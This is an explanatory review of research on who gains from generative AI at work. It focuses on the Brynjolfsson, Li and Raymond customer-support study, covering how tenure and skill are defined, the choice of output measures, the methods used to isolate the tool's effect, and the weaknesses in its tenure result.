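# Who gains from generative AI at work: tenure, seniority and the evidence since Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond

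## What do productivity, tenure and seniority mean in these studies?

Generative AI produces new text, computer code, images or other material from patterns in existing examples. Since employers began giving such tools to office staff in the early 2020s, economists have tried to measure how much more people get done with them and who gains the most. Much of this research builds on *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which followed 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised their output by 15% on average, with most of the gain going to new and less skilled agents. Later studies have partly repeated that pattern and partly reversed it. Some of the disagreement is real, but some arises because researchers use the same words, especially "experienced", to mean different things.

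The finding surprised economists because earlier computers had mostly favoured skilled workers. A conventional program follows instructions that a programmer has spelled out, so it does best at work with explicit rules. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues recount, computerisation reduced demand for people doing data entry, bookkeeping and assembly-line work, raised demand for people who could program, analyse data or do research, and contributed to wage inequality in the United States. Economists call this skill-biased technical change. Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw, for example, found in 2007 that valve manufacturers that adopted information technology then used more skilled labour and required more skill of their machine operators. There were a few hints that AI might not follow this pattern. In 2022 Kanazawa and colleagues studied an older, non-generative AI tool that pointed taxi drivers to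 routes with more customers. It cut the time drivers spent looking for customers by 5%, and the least experienced drivers benefited most.

### Suggestion tools and agents

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word of a passage from the words before it. Engineers train it on much of the public internet, along with digitised books and reference works. By repeating this prediction, the model can write an email or answer a question, and it can write computer code because code is also a sequence of symbols. It learns what a polite refusal looks like from examples, so nobody has to give it rules for writing one. Companies often train a general model further on examples from one job, which is called fine-tuning. The firm that built the customer-support assistant started from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and fine-tuned it on past support chats, giving extra weight to chats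 by top performers. Language models also produce false statements, unpredictably and in fluent prose, so workers in some of these studies spend much of their time on verification (checking whether the output is correct and usable).

The customer-support assistant was a suggestion tool, a system that proposes text or code for the worker to accept, edit or ignore. The original GitHub Copilot, which went on general sale in June 2022, was also a suggestion tool and completed programmers' code as they typed. An AI agent carries out a multi-step task itself and returns the work for someone to check. A support agent, by contrast, is a person. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, distinguish coding agents that a programmer supervises in real time, which spread from early 2025, from autonomous ones that take an assignment and return a finished set of changes. They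 add that the boundary is blurring, since products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work in either mode. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents in projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, dates their rapid growth there to March 2025.

Most of the published evidence predates that growth. The support workers got their assistant mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, and the large trials of Copilot ran in 2022 and 2023. Workers using a suggestion tool still do the job themselves, a little faster, while those using an AI agent shift their effort to giving instructions and reviewing results. There is no strong reason to assume the same people will be good at both.

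### Who counts as experienced?

Tenure, seniority, skill and domain expertise are four different things. Tenure is how long a person has worked for their current employer. Seniority is rank or job level. Skill, in these studies, means a worker's measured performance before they had the AI tool. Domain expertise is how well a person knows the subject of the task, whatever their rank or tenure.

Suppose a senior engineer with ten years at her company joins a project written in a programming language she has never used. She has high seniority and long tenure, but low domain expertise on this project. If an AI tool that handles the language well doubles her speed, researchers who sort workers by rank will record a large gain for a senior employee, while those who sort by knowledge of the language will record a large gain for a beginner. They will therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same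 result about who benefits from AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured skill by ranking each support agent against others at the same employer on speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction, then averaging the ranks and smoothing the result over three months. They measured tenure in months, and their most experienced group was everyone with more than a year in the job. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed trials of Copilot at three companies. At Microsoft, they split developers at the median tenure, which was between two and four years. Someone with eighteen months' service would therefore be in the longest-serving group in the support study but in the "short tenure" group at Microsoft.

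Other studies do not use tenure at all. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the AI evaluation organisation METR, recruited programmers with an average of five years' experience on the project they were working on. Their domain expertise was unusually deep and specific to one project, and AI tools slowed them down. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) classes anyone who opened a GitHub account before 2017 as "experienced". Account age is easy to observe but a poor guide to rank, skill or subject knowledge.

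The choice of definition can change the result even within one group of people. Cui and colleagues split the Microsoft developers in three different ways and estimated how much Copilot raised the number of code changes they submitted. By tenure, the gain was 39% for newer staff and 13% for longer-serving staff. By job level, it was 40% for juniors and 7% for seniors. By earlier output, it was 33% for the less productive half and 24% for the more productive half, a much smaller gap. None of these differences is statistically reliable, so they illustrate the effect of the definition but are weak evidence about who gains more.

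New workers also tend to be less skilled. To separate tenure from skill, a researcher has to hold one constant while varying the other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for months of tenure when they estimate effects by skill, and for skill when they estimate effects by tenure.

### What the output measures count and leave out

The main measure in the customer-support study is resolutions per hour, the number of customer problems a support agent solves in an hour. It combines the length of each chat, the number of chats an agent runs at once and the share that end in a solution. With the assistant, the average chat became 8.5% shorter, but agents handled about 15% more chats per hour because they also ran more chats at once. Measuring only chat length would have missed half the effect. Resolutions per hour leaves out customer satisfaction, which the company surveyed separately. It also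 leaves out the value of good agents' chats as training material for the next version of the assistant, a contribution peculiar to work with AI.

Many experiments measure task time instead. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to build a simple web server and reported that those with an early version of Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task in the summer of 2024 and estimated that the company's internal AI tools saved about 21% of the time. A percentage saving in time means a larger percentage rise in output per hour. If a task takes 21% less time, a worker can do 1 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.27 times as many per hour, a 27% rise. If it takes 55.8% less, output per hour more than doubles. Task time also depends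 heavily on which task the experimenter picks. Becker and colleagues point out that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of what the model saw in training.

Speed is worth little if the work is bad, so studies of writing or consulting usually have someone grade the result. But some participants hand in the AI's text unchanged, which *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), calls "passive pasting". Their grades then measure the quality of the model's work, not their own. If everybody pastes, grades converge even though the weaker workers have become no better at the job. The same review found that more than 70% of experimental studies use simple, well-defined tasks.

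Studies of programmers at their ordinary jobs mostly measure productivity by counting commits, pull requests or releases. A commit is a saved change to the code, a pull request is a bundle of changes submitted for colleagues to review, and a release is a version shipped to users. Cui and colleagues treat the pull request as a rough unit of work, reasoning that its usual size stays fairly stable within one organisation. That size varies more between organisations. Before the trials, Microsoft developers averaged about 0.86 pull requests a week, and those at the consulting firm Accenture about 0.13. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Accenture's changes going into clients' live systems and passing through more rounds of checking.

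Becker and colleagues object to such counts because AI may lead people to write longer code that does the same thing, or to split one pull request into several, which raises the count without anyone accomplishing more. The measured gain also depends on the stage at which output is counted. In data from 2022 to 2026, Demirer and colleagues found that code-completion tools raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by only 10%. Anyone comparing two studies of programmers should check which of these each study measured before comparing the percentages.

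### How researchers isolate the effect of the tool

People who choose to use AI differ from people who don't, and firms that buy it differ from firms that don't. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning the tool by chance, so that the groups with and without it should otherwise be similar on average. Trials can randomise people, teams or tasks. The Microsoft trial randomised individuals and whole teams. In the METR trial, 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks in advance, and each task then had an equal chance of being done with AI allowed or not allowed, so every programmer worked under both conditions. Because they listed the tasks before the random assignment, nobody could inflate the count by splitting tasks afterwards.

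Where an employer has simply rolled out a tool in stages, researchers can fall back on difference-in-differences, which compares the change among workers who got the tool with the change over the same months among those who had not yet got it. The raw figures from the customer-support study show why this is needed. Agents using the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour, while agents who never received it solved 1.7. But the agents who received it were already solving 2.0 beforehand, so part of the 0.8 gap existed before they had the tool. Comparing these agents only with their own earlier performance gives a gain of 0.5, which is still too high because people get better at a job with practice and some months are easier than others. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the calendar month, the individual agent and the agent's tenure, the estimated gain was 0.30 problems an hour. The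 method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which no one can check directly.

Both designs produce estimates with some uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if a study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true effect. Cui and colleagues estimated that Copilot raised pull requests by 26%, and their standard error implies an interval from roughly 6% to 46%, so the tool very probably helped, but the gain could be small or large. When the interval includes zero, researchers call the result statistically insignificant. There may still be an effect that the study was too small to detect, which is a frequent problem when researchers split a sample into novices and veterans.

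Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity. Nine measured task time, four counted commits and one counted lines of code. To compare these measures, they expressed each effect in standard deviations, which describe how widely results vary. The pooled effect was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. It was 0.73 in laboratory experiments but 0.19 in companies, where the interval included zero. Laboratory tasks are shorter and tidier than real work, which is reason enough to be wary of applying percentages from laboratory experiments to an office.

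### Being offered a tool and using it

In the first 29 weeks of the Microsoft trial, only 44% of the developers offered Copilot took it up, many of them towards the end. Cui and colleagues estimate that over that period the offer raised pull requests by 3.9% and actual use raised them by 22.2%, though neither figure is statistically significant. The second estimate assumes that the offer did nothing for developers who ignored it, so the whole 3.9% came from users. Dividing that 3.9% by the extra share of working weeks in which developers had the tool, about 18%, gives the 22.2%. This larger figure describes only the developers whom the offer persuaded to use Copilot, who may not be typical. A manager deciding whether to buy licences would want the 3.9% figure, at least until more staff use the tool.

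By the end of the period studied, 82% of Microsoft's newer developers had adopted Copilot, compared with 72% of longer-serving ones. Even if the tool helped every user equally, offering it would therefore have raised the newer group's output more. The 15% gain in customer support is also the effect of having access to the tool. Adherence, the share of AI suggestions that a worker follows, averaged only 38% in that study.

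### Why slow workers show larger percentages

Percentage gains can make a tool seem to favour less skilled workers even if it gives everyone the same absolute boost. In the customer-support study, the least skilled fifth of agents solved an extra 0.5 problems an hour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a gain of 36%, which implies a starting point of about 1.4 problems an hour. For an agent who started at 2.8, the same increase would be a gain of 18%.

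If every worker solved the same number of extra problems per hour, weaker workers would gain more in percentage terms, but the gap in problems solved per hour would stay the same. Skill compression, a narrowing of the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers, can therefore appear in percentages but not in absolute numbers. In "Generative AI at Work", the choice of scale does not determine whether compression appears, because the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in problems solved per hour.

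## What did the customer-support study find?

The support agents Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied worked for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small and medium-sized American firms. The owners of these firms contact the agents by chat when something goes wrong. Half of all chats concerned payroll, taxes or account access. The rest included bank transfers, subscriptions and rarer matters, such as deducting child support from an employee's wages. About 89% of the agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. The company employed some agents directly and hired the others through four outsourcing firms, but they all did much the same job.

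### The work of a support agent

The average chat lasted about 40 minutes, and the agent spent most of that time working out what was wrong. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a field experiment at Alibaba, also describes this work as technical support for businesses, with relatively long and complex conversations. The company in the customer-support study gave each chat to whichever agent was free, without sorting the questions first, so strong and weak agents should have faced a similar mix of problems.

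The company judged its agents on three measures. Average handle time is how long an agent takes to finish a chat. The resolution rate is the share of chats that end with the problem solved, which the company estimated with an algorithm that used the chat's text and the customer's later contacts. The net promoter score is the percentage of randomly surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not. Agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for hitting targets, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay. Agents could therefore earn more from anything that made them faster without leaving problems unsolved.

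According to industry estimates cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, which costs American employers $10,000 to $20,000 per agent. The company regarded agents in their first two months as trainees and those with more than six months as "very experienced". By that standard, the group with over a year of tenure were veterans, although a hospital or an engineering firm would consider most people with that much service beginners.

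Agents also differed widely in skill. The best ones asked more questions before proposing a solution, which took longer at first but kept them from solving the wrong problem. *Measuring the Productivity Impact of Generative AI* (2023), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the AI tool's developers found top performers identified the underlying fault twice as fast as weaker agents. Before the tool was introduced, agents learned such habits mainly through experience and weekly one-to-one sessions with a manager.

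### The assistant and its rollout

The developer fine-tuned GPT-3 on past chats labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The developer then trained the model further to favour replies that showed empathy, pointed to the right technical documents and avoided unprofessional language.

During a chat, the tool showed the agent, but not the customer, suggested replies and links to the company's internal documentation. Some suggestions were courtesies, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap". Others depended on what the customer had written earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of a customer who cannot track an employee's hours during business trips. If the customer has the premium version of the software, the feature should work, so the agent needs to find the fault; if the customer has the standard version, they need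 to upgrade. When the tool had too little training data on a subject, it made no suggestions.

After a pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020, the company introduced the tool in stages. It limited the number of agents with access, and each agent first had to attend a three-hour online training session. Only two employees of the AI developer ran these sessions. Managers assigned agents to sessions and tried to train members of the same team at different times so that customers would not have to wait. The share of active agents with the tool in an average team rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021. For several months, the researchers could therefore compare agents who had the tool with colleagues in the same office who did the same job without it.

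The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents between September 2019 and June 2021. Of these agents, 3,517 never received the tool, and the researchers observed 1,636 using it in 1.2 million chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could calculate resolutions per hour for only some agents, because the outsourcing firms did not consistently record whether agents had solved the customer's problem. Their main estimate therefore uses 12,295 monthly records from 2,163 agents, compared with 21,839 monthly records from 3,633 agents for the length of chats.

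### The average effect

After adjustment, agents with the assistant solved 0.30 more problems an hour, a 15.2% gain over the 1.97 they had solved before they had it. The estimate was 0.47 when adjusted for little more than calendar month and office. Comparing each agent with his or her own earlier record lowered it to 0.37, and also adjusting for months in the job lowered it to 0.30. Roughly a third of the apparent gain therefore reflected which agents got the tool and the improvement that comes with practice.

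The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and held steady until the data ended, about five months after agents received the tool. Agents had only one training session, so they evidently learned to use the tool quickly.

Average chat time fell by 3.7 minutes from 43 minutes, and the number of chats an agent handled per hour rose by 0.37 from 2.4. The resolution rate rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, a change too small to distinguish from zero in these data. Customer satisfaction hardly changed, with the net promoter score falling by 0.12 points from about 80.

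If agents take on 0.37 more chats an hour and solve 82% of them, they solve about 0.30 more problems an hour, which is the whole estimated gain. On average, then, the assistant helped agents get through more chats but did not make them noticeably better at solving any given problem, although quality rose for some agents and fell for others.

### Who gained, by skill and by tenure

Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided the agents into five groups by skill and, separately, into five by tenure. The table shows how many more problems an hour each group solved with the tool. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

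| Group when the agent received the tool | Change in resolutions per hour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **By skill** | | |
| Lowest fifth | +0.53 | 0.43 to 0.62 |
| Second fifth | +0.32 | 0.21 to 0.42 |
| Middle fifth | +0.30 | 0.22 to 0.39 |
| Fourth fifth | +0.26 | 0.15 to 0.37 |
| Highest fifth | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.14 |
| **By tenure** | | |
| Less than 1 month | +0.71 | 0.58 to 0.84 |
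| 1 to 2 months | +0.39 | 0.31 to 0.47 |
| 3 to 6 months | +0.36 | 0.23 to 0.49 |
| 7 to 12 months | +0.34 | 0.23 to 0.44 |
| More than 12 months | +0.03 | −0.09 to 0.14 |

The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%. The middle three fifths gained close to the overall average, and the differences among them could be due to chance. The most skilled fifth may have had a modest gain or loss, but the confidence interval excludes a gain as large as the average agent's.

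The results by tenure are similar. Agents in their first month solved an extra 0.71 problems an hour, about twice the gain of any other group, and agents with more than a year showed no measurable change. The gain falls at each step, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues call a "clear monotonic pattern", but it hardly falls between one month and twelve months. Agents with seven to twelve months in the job gained 0.34 problems an hour, slightly more than the average for all agents, although the company already counted them as very experienced.

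Everyone with up to a year of tenure gained substantially from the tool, not only novices, though newcomers in their first month gained much more. The study does not show when the benefit disappears, because its last group combines people with thirteen months of tenure and people with many years.

Less skilled agents gained more than stronger ones who had joined at the same time, and newer agents gained more than longer-serving ones of similar skill.

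The tool also affected the quality of work differently across groups. The least skilled and the newest agents worked faster, resolved a larger share of their chats and had more satisfied customers. The most skilled fifth took as long over each chat as before and handled slightly more chats an hour, but their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell. Agents with more than a year of tenure finished chats a little sooner, with no reliable change in the number they handled per hour, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction also fell. The declines in both groups were small but statistically significant.

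If an agent handles slightly more chats but solves a slightly smaller share of them, resolutions per hour stay about the same. This helps to explain why the best agents' output did not change. Judging only by those agents' own work, the company had little reason to give them the assistant.

### How quickly new agents improved

An experience curve shows how output changes with time in the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues drew one for each of three groups: agents who never had the assistant, agents who had it from the day they joined, and agents who received it in their fifth month. All three groups started out solving about 1.8 problems an hour.

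Agents who never had the tool improved slowly and were solving about 2.5 problems an hour after eight to ten months. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 after two months and were solving more than 3 after five months. Agents who received the tool in their fifth month improved as slowly as those who never had it until they gained access. Their output then climbed much faster, along the same path as for agents who had started with the tool.

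On several measures, agents with two months of tenure who used the assistant did at least as well as agents with more than six months who worked without it. That difference of more than four months is large in a job with such high turnover. If more than half of agents leave within a year, many will leave before they can resolve 2.5 problems an hour without the assistant.

The curves also suggest that the tool did more than shorten the training period. If it had only helped agents reach their usual level sooner, those who had it from the start should have levelled off at around 2.5 problems an hour. They went past 3, which agents without the tool did not reach in the ten months shown. Agents who received it in their fifth month also improved quickly, even though they had already finished their training. This is consistent with the gain of 0.36 problems an hour for agents with three to six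 months of tenure.

These curves are weaker evidence than the estimates in the table because they compare groups of people who were not randomly assigned. They also don't show whether the agents with the tool were learning or merely following its recommendations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give this as their reason for avoiding the more familiar term "learning curve" in the 2023 version of the paper.

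### Language, customers and staff turnover

Most of the agents were writing to American customers from abroad, and the assistant improved their English. The researchers had Gemini, a language model from Google, score the agents' messages from 1 to 5 for ease of understanding and for native fluency, meaning how closely they resembled the writing of a native speaker of American English. Scores were already high, with the middle half of agents between about 4.3 and 4.7. The tool raised both scores by about a quarter of a point. Agents in the Philippines gained 0.25 points in native fluency and 0.23 in ease of understanding, compared with 0.16 and 0.13 for agents in the United States. Tenure and skill do not capture this difference between locations.

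Customers also wrote more politely. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the average tone of their messages rose by 0.18 points from 0.14, with the smallest improvement for the most skilled and longest-serving agents. But the customer survey showed no change in satisfaction, and customers were no more likely to recommend the agent after the chat.

Customer requests for a manager also fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 3.8% of chats. Among agents with less than six months of tenure, the share leaving each month fell by about 10 percentage points from 25%. For those with more than a year, it fell by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The turnover estimates are less certain than those for output because an agent leaves only once, so the researchers could not compare agents with their own earlier records.

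Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured agents' productivity but had no data on individual pay, so they could not tell whether agents earned more with the tool. Managers believed that bonuses may have gone up, because the company tied them to the speed of chats and the share of problems solved. But managers also said that companies commonly raise their targets when too many agents meet them. The 2023 version of the paper describes bonuses that depended on how an agent performed relative to others, and it notes that the best agents could lose pay under such a scheme as weaker colleagues caught up with them. The final version instead describes bonuses for reaching specific targets.

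### Why the study is quoted as both 14% and 15%

"Generative AI at Work" went through several versions before the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in 2025, and newspapers, companies and other researchers quote figures from all of them.

| Version | Support agents | Average gain | Gain for weaker or newer agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, April 2023 | 5,000 | 14% | No figure in the abstract |
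| Summary by NBER, June 2023 | About 5,000 | 13.8% | 35% |
| Revised working paper, November 2023 | 5,179 | 14% | 34% for the lowest skill fifth; 46% in the first month of tenure |
| Final version, November 2024, published 2025 | 5,172 | 15% | 36% for the lowest skill fifth; 30% in the introduction |

The reported gain rose from 14% to 15% because the researchers divided the same increase in output by a different average. In both the revised working paper and the final version, the assistant raised output by 0.30 problems an hour. In 2023, Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided this by 2.17, the average over all the monthly records in the analysis, including months in which agents already had the tool, which gives 13.8%. In the final version they divided it by 1.97, the average among agents who later received the tool, measured before they had it, which gives 15.2%. The later figure is easier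 to interpret because it compares the gain with these agents' starting point.

The figures for weaker agents differ for another reason. In 2023, the researchers estimated the effect on the logarithm of problems solved per hour, which measures proportional changes directly. The estimate for the lowest skill fifth was 0.29, or a gain of about 34% (e^0.29 ≈ 1.34). In the final version, they estimated the change in problems solved per hour and converted it to a percentage, which gives 36% for the same fifth. The introduction to that version, however, gives a gain of 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers. The 36% figure is better to quote because it comes from a specific estimate for a clearly defined group.

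In the results of the 2023 working paper, the 34% is the gain for the least-skilled fifth of agents, adjusted for tenure. Many readers have taken it as the gain for new employees, because the abstract attributes it to "novice and low-skilled workers". Agents in their first month gained 46%, according to the same version.

Both sets of figures still circulate because several official pages for the paper were never made consistent. Its page on SSRN, a repository for research papers, was last revised in February 2026 and still gives 5,179 agents, 14% and 34%. NBER's page carries the 2023 abstract above a reference to the published article. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, has updated its page to 5,172 agents and 15%.

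Some descriptive details also changed between versions. The experience curves start at 2.0 problems an hour in the 2023 paper and at 1.8 in the final one. The 2023 paper says the company assigned chats to agents at random, whereas the final version says, more cautiously, that it assigned them by availability without sorting them first. Neither change alters the main estimate of 0.30 extra problems an hour.

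## How well does that study establish the tenure result?

The customer-support study gives strong evidence that the assistant raised the average agent's output, but it is less clear why agents with more than a year of tenure showed no measurable gain. Employers can't assign tenure at random, so even a perfect trial of the assistant could show only that long-serving agents gained less. The reason might be some other trait of people who stay that long.

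### The regression

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the effect of the assistant with this equation:

yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + βAIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Each observation covers one agent's work in one month.

- yᵢₜ is the outcome, usually resolutions per hour, for agent i in month t.
- δₜ is the month effect, which captures anything that changed everyone's output that month, such as tax season.
- αᵢ is the worker effect, the lasting difference between this agent and others.
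- AIᵢₜ equals 1 if the agent had the assistant that month and 0 otherwise, so β is the gain from having it.
- Xᵢₜ stands for the tenure controls, a separate adjustment for each month of tenure, and γ for their sizes.
- εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Suppose an agent solves 1.9 problems an hour in her third month and 2.4 in her sixth, and gets the assistant in between. If agents generally improve by 0.2 between their third and sixth months, and the time of year makes no difference, the regression attributes the remaining 0.3 to the assistant.

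Adding worker effects and tenure controls lowers the estimate from 0.47 problems an hour to 0.30. Without them, the regression compares agents at the same location in the same month. Agents who eventually got the assistant were already solving 0.11 more problems an hour than the others. The regression adjusts for this gap, but it does not compare each agent with their own earlier performance. If the best of these agents got access sooner, or stayed longer afterwards, their ability counts as an effect of the tool. Worker effects correct for this. Tenure controls correct for practice, since every agent has been in the job longer after getting the assistant than before.

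Worker fixed effects remove only differences between workers that stay constant over time. If an agent's output was going to change anyway around the time she got access to the assistant, the estimated effect of the assistant still includes that change.

### Why some agents got access first

The two trainers had other full-time jobs and could run only a few sessions a week, for offices in several time zones, so access dates varied even within teams. A capped budget limited how many agents could have the assistant. Once the company reached that limit, a new agent could get it only when someone who had it left.

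Within those limits, managers chose whom to train and when. If they started with agents who were improving quickly, or who had just had a bad month and were about to recover, the assistant would look more useful than it was. Their choices could also distort the comparison by tenure. If managers picked promising newcomers but trained veterans in no particular order, newcomers would appear to gain more even if the tool helped everyone equally.

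Two results suggest that this was not a large problem. In the ten weeks before agents got the tool, their average chat length stayed within a minute of its level just before access. It then fell by about four minutes in their first week with the tool, which gradual improvement cannot easily explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found similar first-month gains for agents who joined the rollout early, in the middle and late. If managers had started with the agents who stood to benefit most, the early group should have gained more.

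### Checks on the average effect

A more direct check uses an instrumental variable, which affects who has the assistant but should not affect output in any other way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date the first member of an agent's team got access. A manager's opinion of one agent may determine when that agent is trained, but is less likely to determine when the whole team starts. Once a team had started, its members were 31 percentage points more likely to have the assistant. The method assumes that any resulting rise in the team's output came from the members who had it.

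This gives a gain of 0.55 problems an hour, well above the main estimate of 0.30. The effects on chat length and chats per hour are nearly the same, so the difference comes from the share of problems solved, which rises by 7.4 percentage points instead of 1.3. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not explain why that share rises so much more. Agents without the assistant may also have improved once their team had started, for example by copying good replies, which would make 0.55 too high. The researchers also treated all agents with no team information as a single team. The check is useful mainly because it gives no sign that managers' choices inflated the 0.30.

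Another problem is that when an agent gets the assistant, the regression compares her partly with agents who already have it. If their output is still rising because of the assistant, her gain looks too small. Economists have developed several estimators that avoid this comparison, and the table names each after its inventors. The intervals for the first four rows are calculated from the study's standard errors.

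| Method | Extra problems solved per hour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main regression | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Main regression, weighted by number of chats | 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Instrumental variable | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.73 |
| Pilot group compared with all agents without access | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.37 |
| de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
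| Sun and Abraham | 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.71 |
| Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess | 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.71 |

The alternative estimators give gains of 11% to 29% of the agents' earlier output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results similar to their own published estimate of 15%, which is towards the lower end of that range.

The August 2020 pilot would have been the best evidence, because the assistant was assigned at random among its roughly 50 participants, but the researchers had no record of who was in the control group. They could identify the 22 agents who received the tool only because nobody else had it that month, so they compared them with every agent who did not yet have access. That comparison gives up the benefit of randomisation, because the company may not have picked the pilot's participants at random. The estimated gain was 0.20 problems solved an hour, and 22 agents are far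 too few to divide by tenure.

The assistant very probably raised average output, although the size of the gain is less certain than the interval around 0.30 suggests. The study did not repeat any of these checks for separate tenure groups, so its tenure estimates come from the ordinary regression alone.

### Is the tenure pattern really about tenure?

The gain was 0.34 problems an hour for agents with seven to twelve months of tenure and 0.03 for those with more than a year. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have causes other than tenure.

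One common objection is regression to the mean. Any agent's results over three months reflect luck as well as ability. The lowest-ranked group will include some agents who were unlucky and would improve without help, and the highest-ranked group will include some who were lucky and would soon decline. So even if the assistant did nothing, the lowest-ranked agents would seem to gain from it and the highest-ranked would not.

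In reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues plotted the output of the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of agents before and after access. Output rose in all three groups, whereas regression to the mean alone would have lowered it in the strongest third. Regression to the mean therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but it may still account for part of the difference between the groups, because a general rise can hide a small decline caused by luck.

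*Generative AI in Action* reports a randomised trial at Alibaba and groups support agents by their earlier customer ratings. Access to an AI assistant shortened chats by 5.7% for the lowest-rated fifth and had no significant effect for the two highest-rated fifths. A run of unlucky ratings would not by itself shorten an agent's chats the following month, so this is reasonable evidence that weaker agents gained more speed.

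The trial's results for ratings are less convincing. Among the lowest-rated agents with the tool, the average rating rose by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, and the estimated effect of the tool was 0.81. Some of these agents' ratings should have recovered without the tool, so the estimate may include part of that recovery. All the agents in the trial had less than a year of tenure, so the trial cannot test the tenure result for veterans.

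Regression to the mean is mostly a problem for the skill groups, because sorting workers by months of tenure does not pick out those who have recently been lucky or unlucky.

A more serious problem is that the tenure estimates do not hold skill constant. According to the appendix, they control for agents' skill group when they gained access to the assistant. But that group never changes for a given agent, so the agent fixed effect already accounts for it and the control does nothing. To separate tenure from skill, the regression would have to let the assistant's effect vary with both at once.

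Long-serving agents have had more time to improve, so many of them are probably in the higher skill groups, where gains were smaller. Part of the near-zero result for veterans may therefore reflect their skill rather than their tenure. Tenure may likewise explain part of the skill result, because the estimates by skill adjust for the improvement that comes with practice but do not compare the gains of strong and weak agents with equal tenure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the two sets of estimates as isolating the roles of skill and experience, but these regressions cannot fully separate the two.

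It is also unclear whether the tenure estimates account for ordinary improvement with practice. The appendix equation omits the month-by-month tenure controls, but the note under the corresponding figure lists them. If the regression omitted them, the estimated gain from the assistant includes what newcomers would have learned anyway in their first months. On the experience curves, agents without the tool improved by roughly 0.08 problems an hour each month, or about 0.2 on average over the five months after access. Subtracting that would reduce the gain for agents in their first month from 0.71 to about 0.5, still the largest of any group. Omitting the controls could also make veterans look worse than they were, because the regression would compare them with newer colleagues who were still improving.

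The 0.71 estimate also rests on little data from before agents had the assistant. Of the 1,655 agents who received it, 315 have no earlier records, so they add nothing to a before-and-after comparison. Agents who got it within their first month can have at most a few weeks of earlier work, done while they were still in training. The estimate for this group is the largest of the five and probably the least secure.

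### Missing records and staff turnover

Because of gaps in the outsourcing firms' data, resolutions per hour is available for only 56% of the monthly records. This matters if the assistant had a different effect at firms with poor records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can partly address this because they have chat length and chats per hour for all agents, and the newest agents gained most on both. But they group agents by skill using resolution and satisfaction scores, so estimates that control for skill may still leave out many of the agents who lack resolution data.

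The tenure estimates use even fewer records, 8,148 compared with 12,295 for the skill estimates. This is probably because agents who never received the assistant have no "skill group at the time of access", so controlling for it drops them from the analysis. If so, the tenure estimates compare agents who got the assistant earlier with agents who got it later, and an ordinary regression relies more heavily on comparisons with agents who already have it.

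So many agents leave each year that those with more than a year of tenure are the minority who stayed. They may be people who suit the work and would have needed little help from the assistant even in their first month. Better records would not solve this problem. Worker effects do not solve it either, because they adjust for a person's usual output, not for how much that person gains from a tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not address the problem, and data from one company over less than two years probably could not resolve it.

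Agents also left after they got the assistant. If those who found it useless tended to quit soon afterwards, they would contribute few months of data, and the average gain would mostly reflect agents it helped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that their estimate of the assistant's effect on turnover may be too large, since the company may have given access to agents it expected to stay.

The experience curves are more exposed to these problems than the regression because they compare different people throughout. Agents who had the assistant from their first day were hired after the rollout began, while those who never had it include people hired a year earlier. Agents also leave over time, so the later part of each curve covers a smaller and perhaps stronger group than the earlier part.

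The agents who received the tool in their fifth month partly answer this concern, because the same people improved slowly before access and quickly afterwards. But they had all stayed for four months, and a manager had chosen them for access. The often-repeated claim that two months with the assistant are worth more than six months without it is based on these learning curves, so it deserves less confidence than the average gain.

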